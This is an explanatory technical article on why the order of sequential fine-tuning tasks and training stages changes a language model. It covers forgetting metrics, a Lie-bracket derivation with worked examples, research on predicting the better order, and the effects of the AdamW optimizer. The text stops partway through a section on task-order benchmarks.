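# How the order of tasks and training stages changes a fine-tuned model

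## What is sequential fine-tuning, and what counts as an effect of order?

Sequential fine-tuning means training an existing language model several times in a row, each time on different data or with a different method. Each round starts from the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output, that the previous round produced. Running round A before round B generally gives a different model from running B before A, even when the data are identical. The order gap is the difference between the two models' results, all else equal. When the updates are small, this gap comes mainly from the Lie bracket, a vector that combines the gradients and curvatures of the two tasks.

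Sequential fine-tuning starts after pretraining, in which a developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more specialised dataset. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines divides this later training into mid-training, which adds domain knowledge such as code or internal company documents, and post-training, which brings out behaviour such as following instructions. Released models usually go through several rounds of mid-training or post-training.

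### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt x and a target answer y, written by people or a stronger model. The loss is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. Each update makes the example answer more probable, token by token. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, liken this to imitating an expert. SFT depends heavily on the quality of the examples, and errors can compound once the model's own answer departs from what the examples covered.

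Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on comparisons. Each record holds one prompt, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined the loss as

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1; β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its reference; and π_ref is that reference, a frozen model. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference does. If training starts from the reference, the bracket is zero at the first step and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order produce larger updates.

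Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains on prompts that come with an automatic check, such as a known final result for a mathematics problem, and needs no example answers. The model writes its own answers, and in the *Tulu 3* (2024) training recipe it earns a reward only when the check confirms that an answer is correct. Many RLVR systems turn these rewards into updates with GRPO, a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with a penalty for drifting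 from a reference model. If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the prompt provides no signal.

In on-policy distillation, the model, now called the student, also writes its own answers, but a teacher model scores every token. In the simplest version, the score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) gives the example of a token with probability 0.08 under the student and 0.8 under the teacher, which scores log 10, or about 2.3. Averaged over the student's answers, the negative of this score is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two models behave identically. Thinking Machines describes the method as a cross between SFT, which gives feedback on every token of text the student did not write, and reinforcement learning, which gives feedback on the student's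 own text but only one score per answer.

Some methods need more from their starting model than others, which limits the orders that make sense. SFT can start from any model, while RLVR needs one that sometimes succeeds. Thinking Machines generally applied on-policy distillation after mid-training, because the student must already have some chance of producing the tokens that the teacher favours. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference wherever one was available. Jiang and colleagues note that developers usually apply SFT and reinforcement learning one after the other. The machine-learning writer Raschka gives practical reasons for putting SFT before preference training, including that an SFT model can generate plausible answers to compare, but adds that the mathematics of preference objectives does not always require SFT first.

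### Forgetting and how to measure it

Continual learning is training on tasks one after another, usually without revisiting the data from earlier tasks. Its best-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a later task reduces performance on an earlier one. Another is loss of plasticity, in which the model becomes less able to learn from further training. Preventing forgetting can conflict with preserving plasticity, since freezing all of a model's parameters would prevent both forgetting and new learning.

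Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced a standard way of keeping score. After each of T training rounds, the experimenter tests the model on all T tasks. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after round i. Then

$$\text{final average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R(T,i)$$

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left[R(T,i) - R(i,i)\right]$$

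Backward transfer compares the model's final score on each task except the last with its score just after training on that task. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later training helped earlier tasks.

Results from *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* illustrate the formulas. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used plain SFT as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 3,000 examples each of mathematics, science and code, in that order, then repeated the experiment in reverse order. The scores are percentages correct on 500 test questions per task.

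| Model tested | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 30.4 | 88.2 | 72.0 |
| **Mathematics → science → code** | | | |
| After mathematics | 57.2 | 84.2 | 32.8 |
| After science | 29.6 | 86.0 | 15.0 |
| After code | 12.8 | 27.2 | 63.2 |
| **Code → science → mathematics** | | | |
| After code | 50.6 | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| After science | 27.0 | 86.8 | 59.8 |
| After mathematics | 54.8 | 73.2 | 59.8 |

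With mathematics first, the final average is (12.8 + 27.2 + 63.2) / 3 = 34.4. Backward transfer is the mean of 12.8 − 57.2 = −44.4 and 27.2 − 86.0 = −58.8, which is −51.6. With code first, the final average is 62.6 and backward transfer is the mean of −2.2 and −13.6, or −7.9. The order gap in final average accuracy is 28.2 points, but it varies widely across tasks. Science was trained second in both orders, yet it ended at 27.2 with mathematics first and 73.2 with code first, because code followed it in the first order and mathematics followed it in the second.

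Backward transfer also leaves out any loss during a task's own training round, because the formula starts from the score after that round. In the table's second order, the model dropped from 72.0 to 62.0 on code tests during the code round, and this loss does not count. The final average is more informative here. Even the better order ended at 62.6, slightly below the 63.5 that the model scored before any fine-tuning.

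### Task order, stage order and shuffling

The experiment above varied task order, the sequence in which a model trains on different tasks or datasets with the same training method. Stage order is the sequence of training stages that differ in method or purpose, such as SFT before DPO, or safety training (which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests) before or after training on mathematics. Some comparisons change both orders at once. For example, if a developer runs SFT on dialogue and then RLVR on mathematics, reversing the stages changes the order of both the methods and the subjects, so the developer cannot tell from the result which change mattered.

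The order of tasks or training stages is different from the order of examples within one dataset. Training programs normally shuffle those examples at random, and a different shuffle gives a slightly different model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of five small models that differed only in the shuffle had a standard deviation of 0.0072, compared with 0.0076 for five that differed only in their initial parameters. Shuffling and initial parameters also caused similar amounts of variation across the 2,100 fine-tuning runs of the older model BERT in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020). Shuffling therefore adds noise to experiments on task or stage order. Sorting examples from easy to hard, known as curriculum learning, is a separate research subject.

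Training on tasks in sequence can leave a model much less accurate than training on the same examples shuffled together. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With all the examples mixed together, the network reached an accuracy of 0.89 after five passes through the data. When it saw the same examples one task at a time, with five passes over each task, its final accuracy was 0.43.

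### What a fair order experiment holds fixed

A fair test changes only the order and keeps the data, the number of training steps and the starting model the same. Keeping the data the same is simple for SFT and DPO, because the examples are stored in a file. In RLVR and on-policy distillation, the model writes its own training text, so the answers it trains on always differ somewhat between orders. The experimenter can still fix the prompts, the checker or teacher, and the number of answers per prompt. If DPO comes before SFT, the usual reference model does not exist yet, so the experimenter has to choose another and report the choice.

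The number of steps matters because forgetting grows with the length of later training. On the rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's plain network had a backward transfer of −0.08 after one pass over each task and −0.40 after five. Comparing two sequences whose second rounds differ in length would therefore mix the effect of duration with the effect of order.

Models with similar pretraining losses can respond very differently to the same fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks on synthetic statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the data shuffle. The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but after the same fine-tuning on a new geometry task, accuracy on question types outside the fine-tuning data ranged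 from 0.07 to 0.50. A comparison of two task orders should therefore start both from the same saved model, because a difference between starting models could otherwise look like a large effect of order.

Repeated runs with different seeds take the most compute of any requirement and are the easiest to skip. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They calculate that, at that noise level, reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 seeds per configuration, and a 3.2-point difference about 40. Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their 28-point gap is probably too large for noise of this size to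 explain, although the two set-ups differ, so the comparison is loose. The 3.4-point difference in their final code scores supports no conclusion, because it is only about one standard error on a 500-question test.

Changing the seed must also change every random part of training. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the vision-language models' initial parameters but not the data shuffle. All three runs in each group therefore saw the data in the same order, so the reported spread was only a lower bound on the true spread.

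Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, designed their experiment to measure how much results vary even when the task order stays the same. For each of 14 sets of six image-classification tasks, they trained a baseline model, a control with the same task order but a new seed, and a third model with a new order. The control's average forgetting differed from the baseline's by only 0.005, and the new order produced a significantly larger change. They chose the number of task sets with a power analysis, a calculation of how many repetitions a test needs to detect an effect of a given size, and discarded the pilot data they used for it.

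It is practical to test two tasks in both orders, but n tasks have n! possible orders, which is six for three tasks and 40,320 for eight. *TRACE* (2026) covered all six orders of mathematics, medicine and code. Larger benchmarks have to sample orders, and the sample can leave out the most interesting change in order. For example, the three orders of eight tasks in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) all end with the same programming task, so they cannot show what happens when a different task comes last.

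### What a single order leaves open

If Yu and colleagues had run only mathematics, then science, then code, the final scores would have shown that this sequence damaged the model badly, but not whether three rounds of SFT on these subjects must do so. The reverse order indicates that they need not. A reader might also have attributed the high code score to code coming last, but code's final score was almost as high when it came first.

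Studies often compare training sequences without testing the reverse order. In one experiment, *DeepSeekMath* continued the pretraining of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on code and then on mathematics. The model solved 21.9% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without tools. The score was 19.1% with general text before mathematics, 20.5% with mathematics alone, and 17.6% with code and mathematics mixed together. The mixed model did better when it could write and run programs. These runs support the claim that code before mathematics helps more than general text before mathematics. No run put mathematics before code, so the results don't measure the order gap.

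Adding a training stage is a different intervention from changing the order of stages. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen3's developers, whose small model scored 55.0% on a competition mathematics test after SFT on a teacher's answers, 67.6% when reinforcement learning followed, and 74.4% when on-policy distillation followed instead. The gains came from extra training, and the figures don't show how the model would have done with the added stage first. Kirouane and Petrocheilos followed SFT with RLVR and cut the share of answers that ignored the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while a run with random rewards left it about the same. That control rules out the extra steps alone as the cause, but it doesn't test order. Testing whether RLVR belongs after SFT would have required another model that went through RLVR first, with the same prompts, checker and number of steps.

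## Why does training on A then B give a different model from B then A?

Each training update depends on the model's current parameters, so training on task A first changes the updates that task B produces. After one small step on each task, the two orders give almost identical models, and the gap between them is roughly proportional to the square of the step size. After many steps, the gap can be as large as the change from training itself, and the model mostly fits whichever task came last.

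The order matters because the model is trained by gradient descent, which moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The forum post *the training example lie bracket* contrasts this with an ideal learner, which would make the same predictions after seeing a full dataset of independent examples in any order.

### One step on each task

Let θ be the model's parameters and θ₀ their starting values. Task A's gradient g_A lists the slope of A's loss with respect to each parameter. The Hessian H_A is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It describes the loss's curvature, which is how each slope changes as each parameter changes. A gradient descent step of size η on task A replaces θ with θ − ηg_A.

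Suppose the developer takes one step on A and then one on B. The first step moves the parameters to θ₀ − ηg_A. At this new point B's gradient has changed slightly, by B's curvature times the distance moved:

$$g_B(\theta_0 - \eta g_A) = g_B - \eta H_B g_A + O(\eta^2)$$

Every gradient and Hessian on the right-hand side takes its value at θ₀, and O(η²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η². The step on B subtracts η times this new gradient. Repeating the calculation for the reverse order gives the two end points:

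$$\theta_{AB} = \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A + O(\eta^3)$$

$$\theta_{BA} = \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_A g_B + O(\eta^3)$$

The terms in η are the same in both lines, because a sum does not depend on the order of its parts. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3)$$

The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket of the two tasks' updates. A Lie bracket measures how much the result of two motions depends on which one comes first. *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis* (Dherin, 2023) identified it as the term that describes conflict between tasks in continual learning.

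The product H_B g_A is the change in B's gradient when the model moves along A's gradient. If the two losses depend on separate parameters, a step on either task leaves the other's gradient unchanged, so H_B g_A and H_A g_B are both zero and the order makes no difference. The order matters when the tasks share parameters and each task's step changes the other's gradient.

The formula is accurate for small steps in real networks. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, took one step in each order on several small image classifiers. With step sizes of 0.01 or less, the measured gap was within 1% of the predicted one. With a step size of 0.1, the gap was 12% smaller than predicted on one network, because the terms the formula drops had begun to matter.

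### From a tiny difference to recency

Consider a model with one parameter, x. Task A's loss is ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1, and task B's is ½(x + 1)², which is lowest at x = −1. The gradients are x − 1 and x + 1, and both curvatures are 1. Training starts at x = 0 with a step size of 0.1.

If we train on A first, the gradient is −1 and the step moves x to 0.1. B's gradient there is 1.1, compared with 1 at the start, so the second step subtracts 0.11 and x ends at −0.01. If we train on B first, x ends at +0.01. The formula gives 0.1² × (1 × (−1) − 1 × 1) = −0.02, which is the difference between the two end points. The match is exact because quadratic losses have no higher-order terms.

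The gap between the two orders grows with more steps. Each step on a task closes 10% of the remaining distance to that task's best value, so after k steps on A and then k on B, x = −(1 − 0.9^k)². The reverse order gives the same number with a positive sign. The last column of the table shows the result of the bracket formula when each block of k steps is treated as one large step.

| Steps on each task | A then B | B then A | Gap | Gap from the bracket formula |
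|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −0.77 | +0.77 | 1.54 | 8.00 |
| 50 | −0.99 | +0.99 | 1.98 | 50.00 |
| Until convergence | −1 | +1 | 2 | not applicable |

At first, the gap between the A-then-B and B-then-A models grows nearly as fast as the square of the number of steps. Training for five times as many steps makes it about 17 times as large. The gap then levels off at 2, the distance between the two tasks' best values. Each model ends at the best value for its last task because every step on that task removes 10% of what remains of the earlier training's contribution. After 50 steps on B, less than 1% of A's contribution is left.

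A smaller step size does not prevent this order effect if training lasts proportionally longer. With 200 steps of size 0.01 on each task, the end points are −0.75 and +0.75, close to the result for 20 steps of size 0.1. The length of each uninterrupted block matters much more. If training alternates single steps of size 0.1 on A and B until each task has had 20, x ends at about −0.05 or +0.05, depending on which task goes first.

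*Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) solves this example for any number of parameters and any quadratic losses. When the two curvature matrices commute, the gap between the two orders is the difference between the tasks' best parameter values, multiplied by the fraction of the distance to its own task's best values that each block of training covers. In the one-parameter case after 20 steps, that is 2 × 0.88 × 0.88, or 1.54.

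In this symmetrical example, the order determines which task ends up with the higher loss but does not change the average loss over both tasks. When the tasks differ in curvature, the order can change the average too. Suppose B's loss is 2(x + 1)², four times as steep as before, and each task gets 20 steps. Training on A and then B gives an average loss of 1.0, while B and then A gives 3.1, because moving away from the steeper task's best value raises the loss more. An order gap in average accuracy, such as the 28 points that Yu and colleagues measured, also requires tasks that differ in some way.

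Real networks have far more parameters, and some settings may fit both tasks well, so training on B need not undo everything learned from A. Rukhovich and colleagues still found a recency effect when they pretrained a small GPT-2 model on English and Russian text. They began with equal shares of the two languages, then favoured one for 4,000 steps and the other for the next 4,000, so each run saw the same total amount of both. They report that the model usually did better than an evenly mixed baseline on the language favoured last, and worse on the other. The signs in their results table show the opposite, which may be a labelling error. The changes in loss were about 0.004 to 0.035, on losses of around 3.

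They also derived a rule for mixing the tasks. When the bracket affects the loss that the developer cares about, a mixture of two tasks is never locally the best choice, because shifting some of one task's data slightly earlier and the other's slightly later would lower that loss. The rule applies to small changes in a schedule and does not give the best schedule overall. In the bilingual experiment, the bracket correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall for both languages at three of four checkpoints, but its predictions of how much were unreliable.

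### Forgetting as an order effect

In the example with 20 steps on each task, A's loss is 0.007 just after training on A and 1.569 after then training on B, so forgetting on A is 1.56. If A comes last, its final loss is 0.026, so the order gap on A is 1.54. Forgetting and the order gap are almost equal because A's loss is close to zero whenever the model has just trained on A.

Kwapong found the same pattern in neural networks. Kwapong split three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and photographs) into five two-class tasks each, and trained small networks on every pair of tasks in both orders. The rank correlation between the forgetting of A and the order gap on A was between 0.96 and 1.00, where 1 means that both put the runs in exactly the same order. Kwapong points out that this is close to true by construction, for the reason the example shows. The correlation means that predicting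 forgetting and predicting the order gap are nearly the same problem here, but it does not show that the bracket can predict either.

To test that, Kwapong checked whether the bracket could give early warning of forgetting without access to A's data. When training on A ended, Kwapong saved the network's weights, A's gradient and the 20 directions in which A's loss curved most, then used these and B's data to estimate the bracket's size during the first 20 of several hundred steps on B. Kwapong compared this estimate with the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that measures how far training has moved the parameters that mattered for A.

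Each entry in the table is the rank correlation, across 100 runs, between a signal and the forgetting that followed. Forgetting was slow when each task had its own outputs, and accuracy on the well-learned tasks fell by about 1 percentage point. It was fast when all tasks shared the same two outputs, with accuracy on those tasks falling by about 19 to 35 points.

| Images and network | Slow: stored bracket | Slow: EWC penalty | Fast: stored bracket | Fast: EWC penalty |
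|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Clothing | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Photographs, pretrained features | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Photographs, half-learned | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The stored bracket predicted slow forgetting well on the first three rows. It did worse on fast forgetting because the weights soon moved far from the point the summary described. A bracket computed with A's actual data still reached 0.69 on digits and 0.81 on photographs with pretrained features.

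The last row shows a different failure, since even the bracket with A's data did not help. The small network in that row reached only 78% accuracy on a task before moving to the next. When a network has learned A well, A's gradient is close to zero, so the bracket reduces to −H_A g_B and most of the damage to A comes from curvature. When A is half learned, its loss still has a steep slope, and an update for B can raise A's loss by moving up that slope. In slow forgetting, the slope accounted for 57% of the damage in the half-learned network, and the bracket contains no term for it. On the same photographs, features from a pretrained network raised accuracy to 97% and the correlation to 0.76.

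In longer sequences of five tasks with slow forgetting, the stored bracket beat the EWC penalty on two of the three datasets and roughly tied on the third. A simpler estimate of the rise in A's loss, built from the same stored summary, beat the bracket on the digit and clothing datasets. All the networks had fewer than 300,000 trainable parameters and were trained with plain gradient descent, so the results may not carry over to language models.

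### Predicting the better order without running both

A developer usually wants to know which order gives the lower loss on some target task E, which may be one of the training tasks or a separate one. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, estimated this by combining the bracket with E's gradient:

$$L_E(\theta_{AB}) - L_E(\theta_{BA}) \approx \eta^2\,\langle g_E,\; H_B g_A - H_A g_B\rangle$$

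The angle brackets denote a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A should come first if the score is negative, and B if it is positive. In the one-parameter example, if the target is task A itself, its gradient at the start is −1 and the bracket is −2, so the predicted difference is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The actual losses on A are 0.510 for A then B and 0.490 for B then A, so training on A last lowers the loss on A by exactly the predicted amount.

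Rukhovich and colleagues had used the same dot product to examine training runs after the fact, and Sweeney used it to make forecasts. For better accuracy, the planner calculates E's gradient at θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B), a point very close to where both orders end. The full Hessian would be impossibly large for a language model, so the planner calculates only the products H_B g_A and H_A g_B, each of which takes about twice as much computation as a gradient. On Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the planner took 0.8 seconds, while trying both orders with 20 steps per task took 10.8 seconds. With a single step per task, trying both orders was slightly faster than the planner.

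Sweeney tested the forecasts on three kinds of training, each time making one forecast before training began. The tasks were categories of instructions for SFT, preference data from different sources for DPO, and different kinds of text for continued next-token training. The table shows how often the planner picked the better order, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Steps on each task | SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B (480 trials) | DPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B (356 trials) | Next-token training, Llama-3.2-1B (1,020 trials) |
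|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| 5 | – | – | 94.3% |
| 10 | – | – | 89.4% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| 50 | – | – | 65.3% |

Accuracy falls with more steps because the gradients and curvatures change as the model moves away from its starting point. Fine-tuning often runs for hundreds or thousands of steps, well beyond the longest test. The SFT and DPO tests also varied only task order, so they don't measure the effect of changing the order of the SFT and DPO stages.

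The main language-model tests trained only two weight matrices in the last layer, about 1–2% of the parameters, and froze the rest. When Sweeney trained the same matrices in the last eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 80.9%. At a step size of 0.001 on that model, the two orders' losses differed by only about 0.0003 on average after one step per task, so a correct forecast often made little difference to the loss.

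Using the curvature improves the forecasts. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B, the bracket was right 93.6% of the time. A simpler rule, which trains last on the task whose gradient is most closely aligned with the target's, was right 77.5% of the time on the same trials.

With many tasks, Sweeney treats the pairwise scores as a tournament. Each pair's score indicates which task should go first and by how much. The planner adds up each task's scores against all the others, then trains on the tasks from highest total to lowest. Because the Hessian is symmetric, ⟨g_E, H_B g_A⟩ equals ⟨H_B g_E, g_A⟩. The planner therefore needs only one Hessian product per task, H_i g_E, and can compute every total from sums of these products and the gradients. For 85 tasks, that is 85 products to cover 3,570 pairs.

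For three tasks, Sweeney ran all six possible orders in 200 trials. This low-compute ranking found the best order 79.0% of the time, and scoring each complete order from its pairs found it 87.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Running every order of 85 tasks is impossible, so for larger sets Sweeney compared the planner's order with 500 random orders. With 85 programming languages as the tasks, one step per language, and Python as the target, the planner's order ranked at the 99th percentile. With ten languages and five steps each, it ranked at the 86th percentile.

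### Why the forecast can fail on new data

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured order effects in nine language models with between 82 million and 7 billion parameters. They first trained a LoRA adapter on a mixture of five tasks, then took single steps on pairs of those tasks in both orders. Their measure was the distance between the two end points, divided by the total distance that the model had moved. For small steps, the formula predicts that this ratio is ηκ, where

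$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert H_B g_A - H_A g_B\rVert}{\lVert g_A + g_B\rVert}$$

and the double bars denote a vector's length. The order gap therefore reaches 10% of the total movement at a step size of about 0.1/κ. In the seven models whose curvature calculations passed a numerical check, this threshold ranged from 0.000017 to 0.05, depending on the model and the pair of tasks. It could differ by a factor of about 15 between pairs in the same model. A step size that makes order almost irrelevant for one pair may therefore produce a large order gap for another.

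The title refers to the difference between making one update and making two. In the typical run of every model, the gradient alone predicted how the loss would change along a single direction for movements of up to at least 0.01. In 15 of the 41 measurable combinations of model, seed and task pair, the order gap passed 10% at a smaller movement than that. A developer can therefore predict the effect of each update well on its own and still be wrong about the result of doing two in sequence.

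The formula matched these measurements closely, with a median ratio of 1.002 between the measured and predicted gaps, but both gaps came from the same training examples. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko describe the match as a check on the mathematics and the code, and set up a harder test in advance. They calculated the bracket from one sample of examples, took the training steps on a second, and measured the effect on a third, using four new models and all ten pairs of the five tasks.

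The forecast failed this test. The median cosine similarity between the predicted and actual direction of the gap was 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When both used the same examples, it was 0.999. A forecast of no order effect would have predicted the changes in loss far better than the bracket did. Under the test's rules, the overall comparison was invalid because 73 of the 120 combinations required a step size outside the allowed range, so the result is not a clean refutation. The forecast also failed on the remaining 47 combinations.

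This failure is a reason to read Sweeney's high accuracy more cautiously. Sweeney calculated gradients and curvature on training batches and measured the final losses on separate ones, which is a weaker separation than using three different samples. A developer needs a bracket that describes the average effect of a whole dataset, and Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's result suggests that a bracket from one small batch often does not. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because a forecast can have the correct sign even when its direction is mostly noise.

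They also measured κ on three models with up to 1.1 billion parameters. It was typically four times as large when they trained all the parameters as with LoRA, and up to 60 times as large. Order effects therefore begin at smaller step sizes in full fine-tuning. The value of κ also depends on how LoRA represents an update. LoRA stores each change to a weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, and many different pairs have the same product. Switching between these pairs changes the length of the bracket but not the model's behaviour.

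### How the optimizer changes the result

The derivation assumes that each step uses only the current gradient, but most fine-tuning uses the AdamW optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, showed that this memory adds an order effect proportional to η, which is larger than the bracket's η² effect when steps are small.

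Momentum, a simpler method with the same kind of memory, shows why. It keeps a running average m of the gradients. At each step, it replaces m with 0.9m + 0.1g and moves the parameters by −ηm. A gradient that arrives early stays in the average and goes on moving the parameters at later steps. By the end of two steps, the first gradient has had a total weight of 0.19 and the second only 0.10. The order therefore changes even the terms in η:

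$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx 0.09\,\eta\,(g_B - g_A)$$

In the one-parameter example, this gives 0.09 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.018. Training on A then B now ends at about +0.009, slightly nearer to A's best value, whereas plain gradient descent ends nearer to B's. B has less influence because part of its gradient is still in the running average when training stops. If each block of training runs to convergence, the last task still determines the result.

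Sweeney confirmed the difference in scale by fine-tuning LoRA adapters on Pythia-1B, a small open model, with different step sizes. With plain gradient descent, the order gap grew as the step size to the power 1.99, so doubling the step size roughly quadrupled the gap. With momentum, the power was 1.00, so doubling the step size doubled the gap. AdamW behaved like momentum on both Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. When Sweeney lengthened momentum's memory as the step size shrank, keeping the product of memory length and step size constant, the power rose back to 1.96.

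This is probably why Sweeney's planner, which assumes plain gradient descent, did poorly with AdamW. Over 1,020 trials on Llama-3.2-1B, it picked the better order 47.7% of the time with 5 steps on each task, 57.1% with 20 and 46.7% with 50. A version that took AdamW's memory into account scored 59.6% with 10 steps, over 612 trials. So the high accuracies in the earlier table do not apply to AdamW, the optimizer that most developers use.

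The same memory adds to the noise that comes from shuffling examples. Sweeney trained on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 different shuffles of each. Depending on the learning rate, comparing one shuffle of each mixture gave the opposite result from the average in 17% to 44% of cases. At the middle learning rate, the true difference between the mixtures was about half as large as the noise, and by Sweeney's formula a reliable comparison would need about 65 shuffles per mixture. Random shuffling does limit how much the effect builds up over a long run. The effect grows with the square root of the number of short windows if each window has its own random order, but it can grow in direct proportion to that number if every window has the same order.

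### Reading the order from the finished weights

The bracket can also identify which of two models trained on A first. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, computed the difference between the two models' weights and took its dot product with the bracket. By the formula, the result should be positive if the first model trained on A then B, and negative if it trained on B then A. In the one-parameter example, the difference is −0.02 and the bracket is −2, so the product is +0.04, which correctly indicates that the first model trained on A then B.

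The sign was correct in 66 of 72 cases (92%) across four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 50% expected from guessing. It was correct in all 36 cases for the two largest models and in 14 of 18 for the smallest.

The conditions were favourable because each model had taken only one step of plain gradient descent on each dataset, and the test required the original model, both datasets and both finished models. With only one finished model, a similar test was right 78% of the time on Qwen-3-4B and did no better than chance on the other three models. The test that uses both finished models therefore differs from probes that use a single model's internal activations to detect how recently it was trained on something.

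The trace also faded with more training. Sweeney took 20 pairs of Qwen-3-4B models trained in opposite orders and gave both models in each pair the same further updates on a third kind of text. The sign was correct in 18 pairs before these updates, in 15 after 4 updates, and in 13 after 16. Among the 18 pairs that started with the correct sign, the median trace shrank to 27% of its original size after 4 updates and to 7% after 16.

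Sweeney also found that the difference between the orders was concentrated in a small number of tokens. For code and legal text, for example, nine of the 20 most affected tokens were digits. On Qwen-3-4B, reducing the training weight of the ten tokens that contributed most to the gap, according to the bracket, closed a median of 32% of it. Doing the same to equally common tokens not selected using the bracket had almost no effect.

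These experiments also give some evidence that part of the bracket carries over to new data. On three models, Sweeney recalculated the bracket from a separate set of examples, and 93% to 97% of the 20 tokens it affected most stayed the same. With random weight changes of the same size, only 35% to 49% of the tokens matched. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared exact directions across millions of parameters, which is far more sensitive to noise than comparing short lists of tokens, so both findings could be true.

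## How much does task order change results on continual learning benchmarks?

Changing only the task order has shifted a model's final average score by anywhere from less than 1 point to 28 points (Yu and colleagues). The average often hides larger changes on individual tasks, because gains on some cancel losses on others. Task order matters least in systems that train separate adapters for each task. Most tests cover only two or three orders and do not repeat runs with new seeds, so claims that a method is robust to task order often rest on little evidence.

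### Reordering small image tasks

When Bell and Lawrence ran their experiments in 2022, continual learning papers rarely stated the exact order of their tasks. Bell and Lawrence began with synthetic images so they would know how the tasks were related. Each image was a striped pattern, and in each task a small network learned to sort patterns into two categories. They made 21 sets of three tasks, each with a starting task, a task that differed from it only in the angle of the stripes, and a task that differed from it only in their spacing.

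In one experiment, the starting task always came first and only the order of the other two changed. Putting the angle task before the spacing task raised average forgetting by 0.11 and lowered average accuracy by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. Forgetting here is the drop from a task's best accuracy at any point in the sequence to its final accuracy, averaged over the tasks.

In their seed control, a new seed alone changed average accuracy by about 0.05, ten times as much as it changed forgetting. A new task order still changed accuracy by significantly more.

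They then tried to choose a good order by measuring the distance between every pair of tasks and finding the orders with the shortest and longest total distance. They expected the shortest to cause the least forgetting. When they measured distance using the known parameters of the synthetic tasks, the longest order caused 0.056 less forgetting than the shortest. Neither differed significantly from a random order.

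Real tasks do not come with known parameters, so Bell and Lawrence also defined a distance from the curvature of the loss:

$$c(A, B) = g_B^{\top} H_A\, g_B$$

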